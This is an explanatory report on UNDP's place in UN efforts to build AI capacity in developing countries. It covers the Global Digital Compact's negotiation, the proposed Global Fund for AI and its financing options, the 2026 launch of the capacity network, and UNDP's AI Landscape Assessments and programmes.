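# UNDP's role in UN AI capacity-building and the Global Digital Compact

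## How did AI capacity-building become a UN task, and where does UNDP come in?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is the UN's general development agency. Voluntary contributions fund its work in about 170 countries and territories. It is one of several UN bodies that help developing countries with artificial intelligence (AI). The UN calls this help AI capacity-building, which means helping a country gain the skills, data, computing power, models and institutions it needs to use, develop and govern AI. The AI divide is the gap between countries that have these capacities and those that do not.

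Several other UN bodies work in this field. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets technical standards for telecommunications and works on getting people online. UNESCO covers education, science and culture, and its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is part of the Secretariat, the UN's central administration, and coordinates work on AI and on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement. Within each country, the UN's most senior development official is the resident coordinator, who leads a team made up of the heads of all the UN agencies working there, including UNDP's.

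### The Advisory Body and its report

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, took up AI rather late. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from a think tank of developing countries, calls the earlier OECD and G20 principles (both 2019) geographically fragmented, with UNESCO's Recommendation as perhaps the one exception. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI. The first, in March, dealt with "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development, and the second had capacity-building in its title.

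By then the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already turned to outside experts, convening the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* page lists 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations. They came from government, business, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity, so their advice did not bind any government. They described their final report as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse point by point. The report came out on 19 September 2024, according to *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, a notice from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

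That report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), makes the case for UN involvement partly by counting who was missing elsewhere. Of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, the G7 countries were party to all and 118 countries were party to none. But a seat at the table does little for a country that cannot act on what it agrees to, and here the Advisory Body pointed to shortages of skilled people, computing power and data. None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters stood in a developing country. (This is a rough proxy, as the report concedes, because most such clusters lack the graphics chips that advanced AI needs.)

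The Advisory Body also drew on a survey of more than 120 experts. Of those who answered about richer countries, 46% thought it likely that AI would give a major boost to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, within three years. For poorer countries, the figure was 21%. These are guesses, and the survey covered only benefits, but the difference shows why the Advisory Body treated capacity as part of governance rather than leaving it to ordinary aid.

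It made seven recommendations:

1. An independent international scientific panel to report each year on what AI can do, its opportunities and its risks.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, for governments and other stakeholders.
3. A standards exchange, where standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a common register of definitions and standards.
4. A capacity development network linking UN-affiliated centres that offer expertise, computing power and training data.
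5. A global fund for AI, taking money and in-kind gifts from public and private sources, to "put a floor under the AI divide".
6. A global framework for AI training data, covering definitions, provenance and ways of sharing.
7. A small AI office in the Secretariat to support all the others.

The members had also considered an international AI agency, but decided not to recommend one for now because they had found little interest among states in an expensive new organisation.

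None of the seven recommendations gives UNDP a task, though the Advisory Body did propose roles for other agencies. It wanted ITU and UNESCO to help support the scientific panel, and it suggested UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology as a tool for finding a country's gaps. It also wanted the office, ITU, UNCTAD (the UN's trade and development body) and UNESCO to jointly lead the committee that would steer the UN's work in the office's first year, and it mentioned others only as "other relevant" entities.

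UNDP appears in passing. It is on a list of agencies that might lend staff to the new office, and a footnote cites its training programmes and ITU's as examples of existing work. It comes closest to having a role in another footnote, on which agencies could contribute to the policy dialogue. That footnote lists UNDP for "support to national capacity for development" and UNESCO for "ethics and governance capacity", so it divides capacity between two agencies. One shouldn't read too much into how little UNDP appears, though, because the Advisory Body was designing new institutions and left open who would do most of the work in individual countries.

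### What the Global Digital Compact is

On 22 September 2024, three days after the report appeared, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging General Assembly resolution. The compact's five objectives are to close digital divides, widen the digital economy, make online space safer, govern data, and govern AI. It applies only to the non-military domain.

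The Compact met opposition before it was adopted. Negotiators put the text under a "silence procedure", in which a draft counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline, and more than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. When the summit opened, Russia also tried to amend the Pact that includes the Compact.

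The Compact is not legally binding. Euronews (2024) reported the same of the Pact, and added that it was unclear whether states would carry out either agreement. A government that ignores the Compact breaks a political promise, but no court or inspector enforces it. The UN system cannot make up for inaction by governments either. UNCTAD's *GDC implementation map*, which sets out who contributes to which commitment, places primary responsibility for most commitments on member states and other stakeholders, with UN bodies in support. The Compact has more influence within the UN, because states used it to ask the Secretary-General and the President of the General Assembly for specific pieces of work.

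### The Compact's AI objective

The firmest promises in the AI objective concern two new institutions. States committed to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which would assess impacts, risks and opportunities, and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments and all relevant stakeholders. They left the details to later talks, which ended on 26 August 2025 when the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, resolution 79/325 on both institutions, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

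The panel has forty members, who serve three-year terms. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* describes its main job as an annual assessment of existing research, which it presents to the Assembly and the dialogue. Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* reported that the dialogue is also annual. States agreed to a panel very close to the Advisory Body's suggestion of 30 to 50 members and a yearly report, but to only one dialogue meeting a year instead of the suggested two.

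Several paragraphs of the objective cover capacity-building, but in weaker language. States "encourage" international partnerships that would run training, widen access to open models, data and computing power, and help small firms take part. They "will leverage" existing UN and other mechanisms to narrow AI divides. They "will promote" cooperation between richer and poorer countries, and among developing countries, on data sets, affordable computing and local solutions. These provisions are in line with the Advisory Body's thinking, but they create no institution and give nobody in particular responsibility for the work.

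The only task with a deadline is in the paragraph on funding, where states ask the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building and submit them during the Assembly's 79th session, by September 2025. The options were to take account of the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund and complement existing UN funding mechanisms.

### What states accepted, softened and left out

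The second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) dates from 26 June 2024, almost three months before the Advisory Body's final report. The two groups were working on the same questions at the same time, so the negotiators were not simply cutting items from the experts' list. The Advisory Body had already published an interim report in December 2023.

| | Advisory Body, September 2024 | Draft of 26 June 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
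|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Annual report and quarterly digests | Annual reports | A panel, with no reporting schedule |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, among member states | No frequency; all stakeholders take part |
| Standards | New standards exchange | Call on standards bodies to collaborate | Call on standards bodies to collaborate |
| Capacity network | New network of centres | Use of existing mechanisms | Use of existing mechanisms |
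| Money for capacity | Global fund | Secretary-General to establish a global fund | Secretary-General to develop voluntary options |
| Data | Framework for AI training data | Talks towards international data governance arrangements | Working group on data governance |
| Office | AI office in the Secretariat | Commitment to establish a digital office | Request for a proposal for such an office |

The fund is the clearest loss. In the June draft, states would have requested the Secretary-General "to establish a Global Fund for AI for Sustainable Development", to approach possible public, private and philanthropic contributors, and to report within twelve months. Two weeks later, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3 silence procedure* (2024) of 11 July dropped the fund and included only an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options. The September text changed the invitation to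 a request and added a reference to the Advisory Body's fund, but it also added the word "voluntary". The final wording is therefore slightly stronger than July's but much weaker than June's. The drafts do not identify the governments behind each change.

Smaller edits point the same way. The June draft encouraged "increased public and private investment" in AI capacity, while the adopted text stresses investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". A mention of "talent, data and compute capacities" became a general reference to AI capacities. In the Compact's section on digital skills, a target of basic skills for 80% of people was replaced by maximum coverage "for as many as possible".

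The aims themselves survived. The pledge to help countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI is the same in June and September, and the paragraph on partnerships barely changed. It seems that states had little trouble agreeing that capacity-building was a job for international cooperation, and a lot more trouble with anything that looked like a bill. (The network, which neither version of the Compact contains, did launch in Geneva in July 2026 with UN support.)

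In a more general paragraph on financing near the end of the Compact, states also mention pooling investments, and they give as one example the Digital Window of the Joint SDG Fund, a shared fund for UN agencies' work in countries. According to the Advisory Body, the fund's digital transformation stream had so far paid for only one project, with $250,000 split equally between ITU and UNDP.

### The paragraph that names UNDP

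UNDP is named once in the adopted Compact, in the closing part on follow-up and review rather than under the AI objective. In that part, states "recognize the contribution" of all UN entities to digital cooperation, "including but not limited to" ITU, UNCTAD, UNDP and UNESCO. They also invite these bodies and the UN's human rights office to support the Compact's implementation "within their existing mandates".

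The list is open-ended and doesn't assign subjects to the four bodies it names. They appear in alphabetical order by full name, so the order is not a ranking. Elsewhere, the Compact affirms ITU's "important role" in connectivity and uses UNESCO's Recommendation as a reference point in the AI objective, but it contains nothing comparable for UNDP.

The phrase about existing mandates means that the paragraph gives no agency new authority. UNDP's work on AI still falls under the mandate it had before September 2024. This may not limit UNDP much in practice, since a general development agency can count many kinds of work as development. But other agencies whose mandates touch on AI have the same latitude.

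This wording, too, came late. In both the June and July drafts, states would have *requested* the four agencies to support implementation, "particularly in relation to actions to close the digital divides". The final text uses "invite" and omits the clause on digital divides, which was the part closest to UNDP's own work. The change of verb could be a matter of etiquette, because ITU and UNESCO have their own governing bodies and the General Assembly usually invites such agencies to act, whereas it requests action from the Secretary-General. That would not explain why the clause on divides was also removed.

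The Compact's next sentence covers country-level work without naming UNDP or any other single agency. In it, states recognise the role of the UN's regional economic commissions and of "United Nations country teams" in supporting regional and national stakeholders "to advance digital transformation". The Compact thus links work inside countries to the whole country team, which the resident coordinator leads and in which UNDP is one participant. The sentence also refers to digital transformation in general, without singling out AI. How far UNDP can still claim the country-level role as its own depends on what it does in countries.

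States can revisit all this at a high-level review of the Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Secretary-General is to provide a progress report for the review. During the current session, the 81st, the Assembly's President is due to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, to work out how the meeting will run.

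## What happened to the proposed AI network and global fund?

National AI centres launched the proposed AI network in Geneva on 5 July 2026, with UN support. The Global Fund for AI is still a proposal more than two years after the Advisory Body recommended it, and there is no public record of any pledges to it.

### What the Advisory Body proposed

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI meant the network and the fund to work together. The network's centres would train public officials in governing AI, and they would offer trainers, computing power and data to researchers and social entrepreneurs working on local problems. They would also run online courses, fellowships and "sandboxes" (controlled settings for testing AI systems before use). The fund would collect money and gifts in kind and distribute them, partly through these centres. It would pay for data sets, testing tools, a library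 of models for development work, and shared computing time for developers who cannot get it in their own countries.

The Advisory Body wanted this to give poor countries enough capacity to see what AI could do for them, adapt models to local needs and join international projects, but did not expect it to bring them level with the leaders.

The UN's existing Joint SDG Fund, which has a digital window, might have served the purpose of the proposed global fund. The Advisory Body cited it as an example of three problems with existing UN funds: they struggle to raise money from companies and other new sources, have little expertise in AI, and do not always pay anyone outside the UN system. A ministry or university may therefore have to wait for a UN agency to run a project on its behalf.

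### The five tiers and the minimum capacity

Guterres answered states' request for financing options with a report dated 2 July 2025, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). He starts with what countries need and sorts the countries into five tiers of "AI maturity".

| Tier | Name | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | No national strategy, or no plan for carrying it out; unreliable power and internet; very few experts |
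| 1 | AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or government; first pilots in health, education or farming |
| 2 | AI ready | A national data centre or mid-sized cluster; a strategy in operation; some start-ups |
| 3 | AI-enabled | Wide use of AI in business and government; advanced cloud access; stable power |
| 4 | AI developers | Companies and labs that train large general-purpose models and do frontier research |

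The tiers have no numerical cut-offs, and Guterres does not say which countries belong where. Countries in each tier need a different kind of funding. Grants are most useful in tiers 0 and 1, where private investors see little prospect of a return and the remaining sources are domestic revenue, aid and philanthropy. In higher tiers, development bank loans and mixed public-private deals become realistic, and countries in tier 4 can often rely on private capital.

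A tier 0 country first needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" AI capacity: skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international cooperation. With these, its government could try out AI in its own services, write laws with some understanding of the technology and take part in international talks on standards. The country would usually also need a national AI centre to manage shared equipment and lead training, and this centre could then join the network.

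According to a Stanford University index, 59% of UN member states had no national AI strategy in 2024, and among the least developed countries the figure was 84%. If anything, these figures understate the problem, because many countries that have a strategy lack a clear plan for implementing it.

### How the fund would work

The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. A few might go on towards tier 2. Guterres does not say how many countries the group would include or what each would cost, so it is hard to judge whether the sum is right. He expects the countries in most need to be mainly least developed, landlocked or small island states, and the UN counts 92 members in those categories. An equal split among the 92 would give each $11 million to $33 million, which could cover training, cloud computing and some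 local equipment, but not a large data centre.

The fund's administrator would hold the money, while a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including recipients' representatives, would guide decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposals. Smaller donors and civil society would have an advisory group, and the fund would publish contributions and decisions. It would be temporary, with goals set at the start and a plan to close once it had met them.

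Some of the money would be ordinary grants. For the rest, Guterres suggests payment by results, as used by the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. A country would receive each instalment after reaching an agreed milestone. This gives donors some assurance, but it may be harder to apply to AI, which has no measure of success as clear as the number of people treated for a disease.

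### Where the money would come from

Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the core funding, and more inventive options are meant to supplement it. In the most concrete of these, a group of large technology platforms would voluntarily donate about 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant" technology transactions.

At the lower rate, a $100 purchase would bring in one cent, so raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion of transactions ($3 billion ÷ 0.0001), roughly what the US economy produces in a year. At the higher rate, the same purchase would bring in five cents, and $6 trillion would be enough. If the platforms spread the $3 billion over four years, they would need between $1.5 trillion and $7.5 trillion of transactions a year, depending on the rate. Whether that is plausible depends on which transactions are "relevant", a term Guterres does not define.

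His precedent is the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than two decades. Passengers must pay the charge in countries that levy it, whereas technology companies could stop giving.

Exchanges for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies could also make a similar contribution, development banks could add loans to the fund's grants, and creditors could cancel debt in return for spending on AI. Donor governments could also make binding pledges over 10 to 20 years. A treasury manager would then sell bonds backed by those pledges to make the money available at once. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years this way, but the method still needs governments willing to commit.

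### Coordination and gifts in kind

Two other parts of the plan would need much less money. One is a platform where funders of AI projects would meet, perhaps every quarter, to compare plans, spot gaps and agree on how to measure results. It would not finance anything itself, and each funder would still decide where its money went.

The other is a service that matches in-kind donations with countries that ask for them. A company might offer computing credits or training, for example, and a university might share data sets. Guterres also envisages companies selling their services at cost or at a discount, and gaining access to new markets and skilled workers in return. Although this is more commercial than a donation, it could still be a good deal for a country with no computing power of its own. The country might, however, end up dependent on one supplier.

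### The network's launch

Guterres ended his July 2025 report by inviting governments to create centres and offer them to a UN-supported network, which could therefore start without waiting for a donor or a vote. By the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the network had 14 member countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*.

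The network's full name is the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. The most detailed account of its launch is *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), a Chinese-language announcement by Fudan University, which is a member. ODET promoted the network, and institutions from China, Senegal and India were among those that led the preparations, which took almost two years. The members came from 19 countries and organisations. At the launch ceremony, representatives of institutions from twelve countries and the African Union signed a cooperation framework. The countries were Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Vietnam.

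The United States is not on either list. China is prominent in the network. By Fudan's own account, its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance led the planning for an interim secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reported that China's deputy representative in Geneva offered to help the network find more partners.

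The members plan a shared curriculum, wider access to open computing and data, and academic exchanges, which is close to what the Advisory Body proposed. But in the original design, the fund would have channelled resources through the centres. Without it, the network depends on what its members and their governments choose to contribute. Five months after the launch, it is too early to say how much computing power or training will reach countries that have neither.

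### The fund since July 2025

The General Assembly could have taken up the fund in December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/173 at the end of a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development. The finance and AI sections of its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* do not mention the fund. States asked UN agencies to map their existing AI training and fill gaps, including through a fellowship for government officials. They also invited ITU to set up a task force on financing digital development, which is to report in 2027. The fellowship is to draw on existing UN capacities and the task force on "existing resources", so neither came with new money.

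This was a compromise. The G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, sought stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, according to the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2025). The European Union and others wanted to keep to what the Compact already provided, and the final text is mostly closer to their position.

The UN regards the matter as closed as far as the Compact is concerned. Its tracking page for the request, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone, submitting the report, and marks it as completed.

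Guterres continued to press for the fund at the New Delhi summit, where he set a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. He described the call as "encouraged by the General Assembly", though the Assembly had only requested options. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) mentions no donors.

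Five months later, on 6 July 2026, he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the day after the network's launch, and promised to submit recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly "shortly". The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript, also records him calling public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" beside private spending on AI infrastructure. The South Centre, a think tank, urged governments in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) to establish what it still called the "proposed" fund. The co-chairs agreed in their summary that sustained investment was essential, but the digest in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* does not mention a fund.

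The latest appeal came in November 2026 from an AI safety summit in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, to give countries a basic level of computing power. This resembles one part of the minimum AI capacity, but Xinhua's report mentions neither the Global Fund nor any sum of money.

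By early December 2026, there was no sign that the Assembly had decided to create the fund, and no administrator or contribution was publicly known. It is unclear whether Guterres has sent the recommendations he promised in July. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will probably have to find the donors.

### Is a new fund worth having?

The main argument for the global fund is that some countries would otherwise be left out. In early 2025 an African summit resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of investment. But several such announcements had no clear source of money, and most are national or regional. Guterres calculates that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the recent initiatives. Markets are unlikely to fill that gap, for the reasons already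 given about tiers 0 and 1.

Critics can reply that another fund would add to the clutter. Guterres concedes much of this, listing duplicated administration, competition between funds and pilot projects that never expand among the risks. In response, he proposes the coordination platform and promises that the fund would complement the UN's existing ones. This is reasonable, but it supports the platform more than the fund, because funders could coordinate without a new one. He also doesn't compare a new fund with the cheaper option of fixing the Joint SDG Fund, for instance by hiring AI specialists and letting it pay governments directly.

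A more practical worry is that the fund would compete with UN agencies for donors. UN agencies seek money from many of the same governments and foundations, and UNDP has its own AI investment initiative with the African Development Bank. The fund would avoid this problem only if it attracted new donors, such as the technology platforms, and none has publicly come forward.

Donor fatigue is also a problem. Guterres acknowledges that public budgets are tight and argues that spending on AI capacity is an investment rather than charity, because countries that gain it become new markets. This is in some tension with his argument for grants, that the poorest countries offer returns too low to attract investors. Both can be true over different periods, but a company or finance ministry would have to pay now for benefits that may be many years away and go largely to others.

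Relying on companies could also give them undue influence. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI Now Comes the Hard Part* argues that any voluntary mechanism needs safeguards against conflicts of interest. A firm that sells cloud services, for example, would have an interest in how poor countries spend their first computing budget. The proposed governance addresses this with independent panels, public accounts and limits on commercial interests in the advisory group, although the details are not yet settled.

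### UNDP's part in the network and the fund

UNDP does not appear in either Fudan's or Xinhua's account of the network's launch. The members are mainly national centres, and ODET is the UN office behind them. UNDP's chief digital officer, Robert Opp, did co-host a session on bridging AI divides at the Global Dialogue that week, and he called the issue a "top priority for UNDP", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

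UNDP could have a larger role in the fund. It hosts the Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, which administers pooled funds for the UN system, including the Joint SDG Fund. A pooled fund combines contributions from several donors under one administrator and one steering committee, and Guterres recommends this model. The office would be a natural candidate to administer the new fund, but he refers only to "a relevant administrative agent". He also sees possible roles for development banks in the fund's governance and operation, so the work could go elsewhere.

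Even if the office were chosen as administrator, UNDP would not control the money. An administrator receives contributions, transfers them and accounts for them, while the steering committee guides their use. UNDP might separately get a seat on that committee or receive grants to run projects. If it did all three, donors would want those roles clearly separated.

How much UNDP gained would depend largely on who could receive grants. If the fund paid governments and national centres directly, as the Advisory Body's complaint about existing funds implies, UNDP would have to persuade them to use its services. One such service is its AI Landscape Assessment, a method for reviewing a country's ability to use and govern AI. The United Nations report cites it among the UN initiatives that need more money and better coordination.

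The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is starting to work in the same area. In September 2026 it scheduled the launch of a Blueprint for National AI Strategies, which guides a government from its first mandate to an adopted and costed strategy, according to the programme for its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. Lesotho is the first country to use the Blueprint, starting with access to computing power under tight limits on energy and water.

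## What does UNDP do on AI in developing countries?

UNDP mostly helps governments prepare for AI. It reviews their ability to use and govern the technology, helps them write national strategies and trains their officials. It also gives some developers access to computing power, and in 2026 it began seeking investment for AI in Africa and testing alternatives to the big cloud companies. So far it has reported mostly on its activities, such as assessments finished or countries reached, and much less on what changed as a result.

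### What the Strategic Plan promises

Digital and AI transformation is one of three "accelerators" in UNDP's current plan, which runs from 2026 to 2029. The accelerators, which also include gender equality and sustainable finance, are meant to speed up work on all of UNDP's objectives, from reducing poverty to protecting the environment.

In the plan, UNDP (2025) promises to help institutions and people use digital technology and data, and to support digital public infrastructure such as payment and identity systems. It will advise governments on laws and policies for the safe use of "digital and emerging technologies". It also intends to work with ITU and development banks on financing infrastructure, and with the G7, the G20 and the OECD on local AI ecosystems in the global South. A new Digital, AI and Innovation Hub brings its specialists together.

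Most of these promises are about digital technology in general, and none includes a number. The plan's figure of more than 120 countries supported also covers all kinds of digital work.

UNDP's core resources, which donors do not tie to a particular project, have fallen to 12% of its total. UNDP says it will keep investing in its digital and AI capabilities despite austerity measures, but with so little flexible money, AI work in a given country will often need funding from a donor or the country's government.

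The measures of success are in a separate document, UNDP's *Integrated Results and Resources Framework (IRRF)* (2025). Four of its indicators for work in countries cover AI. They count:

- public institutions that have benefited from measures to improve "digital, data, and/or AI capacities";
- people who have benefited from such measures;
- policies, strategies, regulations and laws that support responsible use of AI;
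- countries that have made progress on AI readiness, according to an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights.

The second indicator could count someone who took a basic computer course and learned nothing about AI. The third counts documents, regardless of what happens to them afterwards. The readiness index comes closest to measuring a real effect, but UNDP treats outcomes at this level as the combined work of governments, UN agencies, banks and companies, so a rise in the index would not show what UNDP contributed. In the version of 8 July 2025, the columns for baselines, yearly milestones and 2029 targets are still empty.

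### The AI Landscape Assessment

UNDP's work with many governments starts with an AI Landscape Assessment (AILA). UNDP had completed 26 of these by July 2026 and had 10 more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

These assessments came about through a mix of government demand and UNDP's own priorities in each country. According to the slides in UNDP's *AI in Eurasia*, headquarters invited country offices in that region to express interest in several kinds of AI support, including AILAs, and countries were then selected. A government's request may therefore come after an offer from UNDP, so the number of assessments is a weak measure of unprompted demand.

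An AILA has three pillars:

- **Government as enabler of AI:** whether the state creates the conditions for others to develop and use AI, for example through skills, funding and infrastructure.
- **Government as user of AI:** whether public bodies have the data, staff and systems to use AI in their own services.
- **Ethical AI:** whether there are rules and safeguards to protect people.

The team begins with desk research, then conducts surveys and interviews, and finally checks its findings with local participants at validation workshops. The government receives an assessment of its capacities and gaps, with recommendations it can use in a national strategy. In Montenegro, for example, UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025) suggested concentrating on tourism, environmental management and public administration while investing in skills and infrastructure. This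 was more directive than an earlier readiness assessment, in which UNDP avoided judging which sectors mattered and offered to help governments decide.

Governments can be closely involved in UNDP's AI assessments. Mongolia's government carried out its assessment jointly with UNDP, according to UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment of Mongolia* (2025). Joint work probably makes officials more willing to act on the findings, but it also makes the assessment less independent.

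### Guatemala, from assessment to policy

UNDP included Guatemala in its AI Sprint, the global initiative through which it offers AILAs and other AI support. The Presidential Commission for Open and Electronic Government led Guatemala's assessment with UNDP's help. The Joint SDG Fund paid for it through a programme on digital public services that UNDP carries out with UNESCO, UNICEF and national institutions.

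The Joint SDG Fund's *Guatemala Advances Toward Inclusive and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the main consultations took place in September 2025, a month before the formal launch. Ten experts met on 9 September, and the next day 56 people from 35 institutions, including companies, universities and civil society groups, attended a national workshop.

Guatemala scored 2.0 out of 5 in the early results, published in February 2026. This is the second of five phases, called "opportunistic", in which public bodies use AI here and there without national coordination. Mobile coverage and access to cloud services were good. But the country had no AI strategy, no advanced computing and no binding standards for data quality, and its regulation and ethics were rated only "basic". The most serious obstacle was a shortage of specialists. People were using AI tools, but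 too few could build or oversee them, so the country relied on systems from elsewhere.

The assessment's recommendations included a national strategy with clear leadership and lasting funding, rules for responsible use, and places to test AI safely. The government has since started on the strategy:

- **July 2026:** officials held meetings with state institutions to prepare an AI strategy for the executive branch, according to the Ministerio de Gobernación's *Avanza proceso de construcción de la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).
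- **September 2026:** the science secretariat, Senacyt, expected to finish a government strategy by the end of the year. A national policy would follow in 2027 and settle which institution leads, according to Prensa Libre's *Guatemala prepara su estrategia de inteligencia artificial* (2026).
- **November 2026:** work on a national strategy was getting under way, with consultations planned, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Guatemala pone en marcha la elaboración de su Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026).

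It is unclear whether the government strategy and the national strategy are one document or two. Either way, fourteen months after the consultations, Guatemala was doing what the assessment had recommended but did not yet have a national strategy. It is hard to say how much of this is due to UNDP, because UNESCO, UNICEF and Senacyt were working on the same subject.

Some countries have gone further than an assessment. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* reports that the government of Mauritius has launched its AI strategy after a consultation that UNDP helped to run. UNDP also helped shape strategies in Zimbabwe and Ghana and trained officials to carry them out. An adopted strategy is a firmer result than an assessment, but it does not show that any public service has improved. Readers also cannot tell from *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* how many of the 26 assessments led to new policy, because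 UNDP chose not to review the countries one by one.

UNDP concluded from its assessments that AI often arrives before a government is ready for it, through software that ministries buy or projects in a single sector. It therefore now sees an assessment less as preparation and more as a way to find out where a country already depends on outside suppliers or faces new risks. That seems right, but it also means that a national strategy may come too late to influence the first purchases.

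### Training, languages, safety and computing power

The AI Sprint supports more than 60 projects in over 40 countries, or about one and a half per country. MOPAN, a network of donor governments that assesses international organisations, identified fragmented project work as the main constraint on UNDP achieving results at scale.

Many of the figures for UNDP's programmes come from its reporting under the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of principles that governments, companies and civil society groups can endorse. UNDP and Germany's development ministry (BMZ) launched the declaration in June 2025. Their report *One Year of the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2026) is a "curated overview" of what endorsers had contributed, so UNDP helped select the evidence about its own work. The table combines these figures with one on languages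 from UNDP's AI Sprint page.

| Programme | Activity reported | What would show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training of officials | Public-sector leaders in more than 80 countries | Officials who buy, use or regulate AI better than before |
| Local-language data | 10 countries supported | AI tools that work well in those languages |
| Trust and safety | 17 teams brought together in one lab | Governments that use the teams' tools to prevent harm |
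| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | 1.5 million GPU hours, 54 innovators, more than 65 collaborations | Products that people use and companies that last |

For UNDP's own programmes, neither source gives figures on the effects in the last column.

**Training.** The figure of 80 countries covers both the Digital Capacity Lab, UNDP's training programme for public officials, and other work in countries, and it includes "emerging technologies, including AI", not AI alone. On its AI Sprint page, UNDP counts only 10 countries trained in AI for government. A count of countries also doesn't show how many people were trained. Among other endorsers of the Hamburg Declaration, the German programme FAIR Forward reported training more than 256,000 people, and the East African Community reported training 320 policymakers in eight countries.

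In Eurasia, UNDP planned to teach its country offices an introductory AI course online so that they could repeat it for local officials, with in-person sessions in Bosnia and Herzegovina and Ukraine. In *Seeing Around the Bend*, UNDP dismisses most AI training for governments as "shallow awareness-raising" and says it also wants officials who can question AI systems and help design them. UNDP would have to look at what officials do after the course to know whether it succeeds.

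**Languages.** AI is reliable in fewer than 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to UNDP's *Every Language Matters*. Under the initiative of the same name, UNDP and local partners trace the steps from raw speech or text to a working AI tool, look for where progress has stalled, and test a solution there. Through the initiative, UNDP and partners including the universities of Pretoria and Lagos have prepared a guide to digitising oral material. UNDP also looks for licensing terms that benefit local people, as its chief digital officer, Opp, explains in *AI for Development*. Without such terms, a community could give away its recordings for little in return.

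**Trust and safety.** The 17 teams worked on tools to help countries identify and respond to harm from AI. UNDP also advises individual governments, and its work in Rwanda showed that institutions needed to coordinate better on AI risks and on how to escalate problems.

UNDP designed the AI Hub for Sustainable Development with Italy's G7 presidency and leads it with Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy. The hub has 18 partner countries and focuses on Africa, where only 5% of AI innovators have the computing power they need, according to Opp. The G7's digital ministers renewed their support in May 2026.

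A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, so 1.5 million GPU hours equal about 171 processors running non-stop for a year. If the 54 innovators shared the hours equally, each would have about three processors for that year. This is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, but far too little to build a leading model from scratch. UNDP describes the hours as "mobilized", which does not show how many the innovators have used.

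UNDP also uses AI itself in some countries. Its Accelerator Labs, innovation teams in country offices, analyse satellite and drone images to find crop diseases in Cameroon and Cabo Verde and piles of waste in Guatemala and Serbia, according to UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence*. UNDP does not say there whether farmers lost fewer crops or cities removed more waste as a result.

### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

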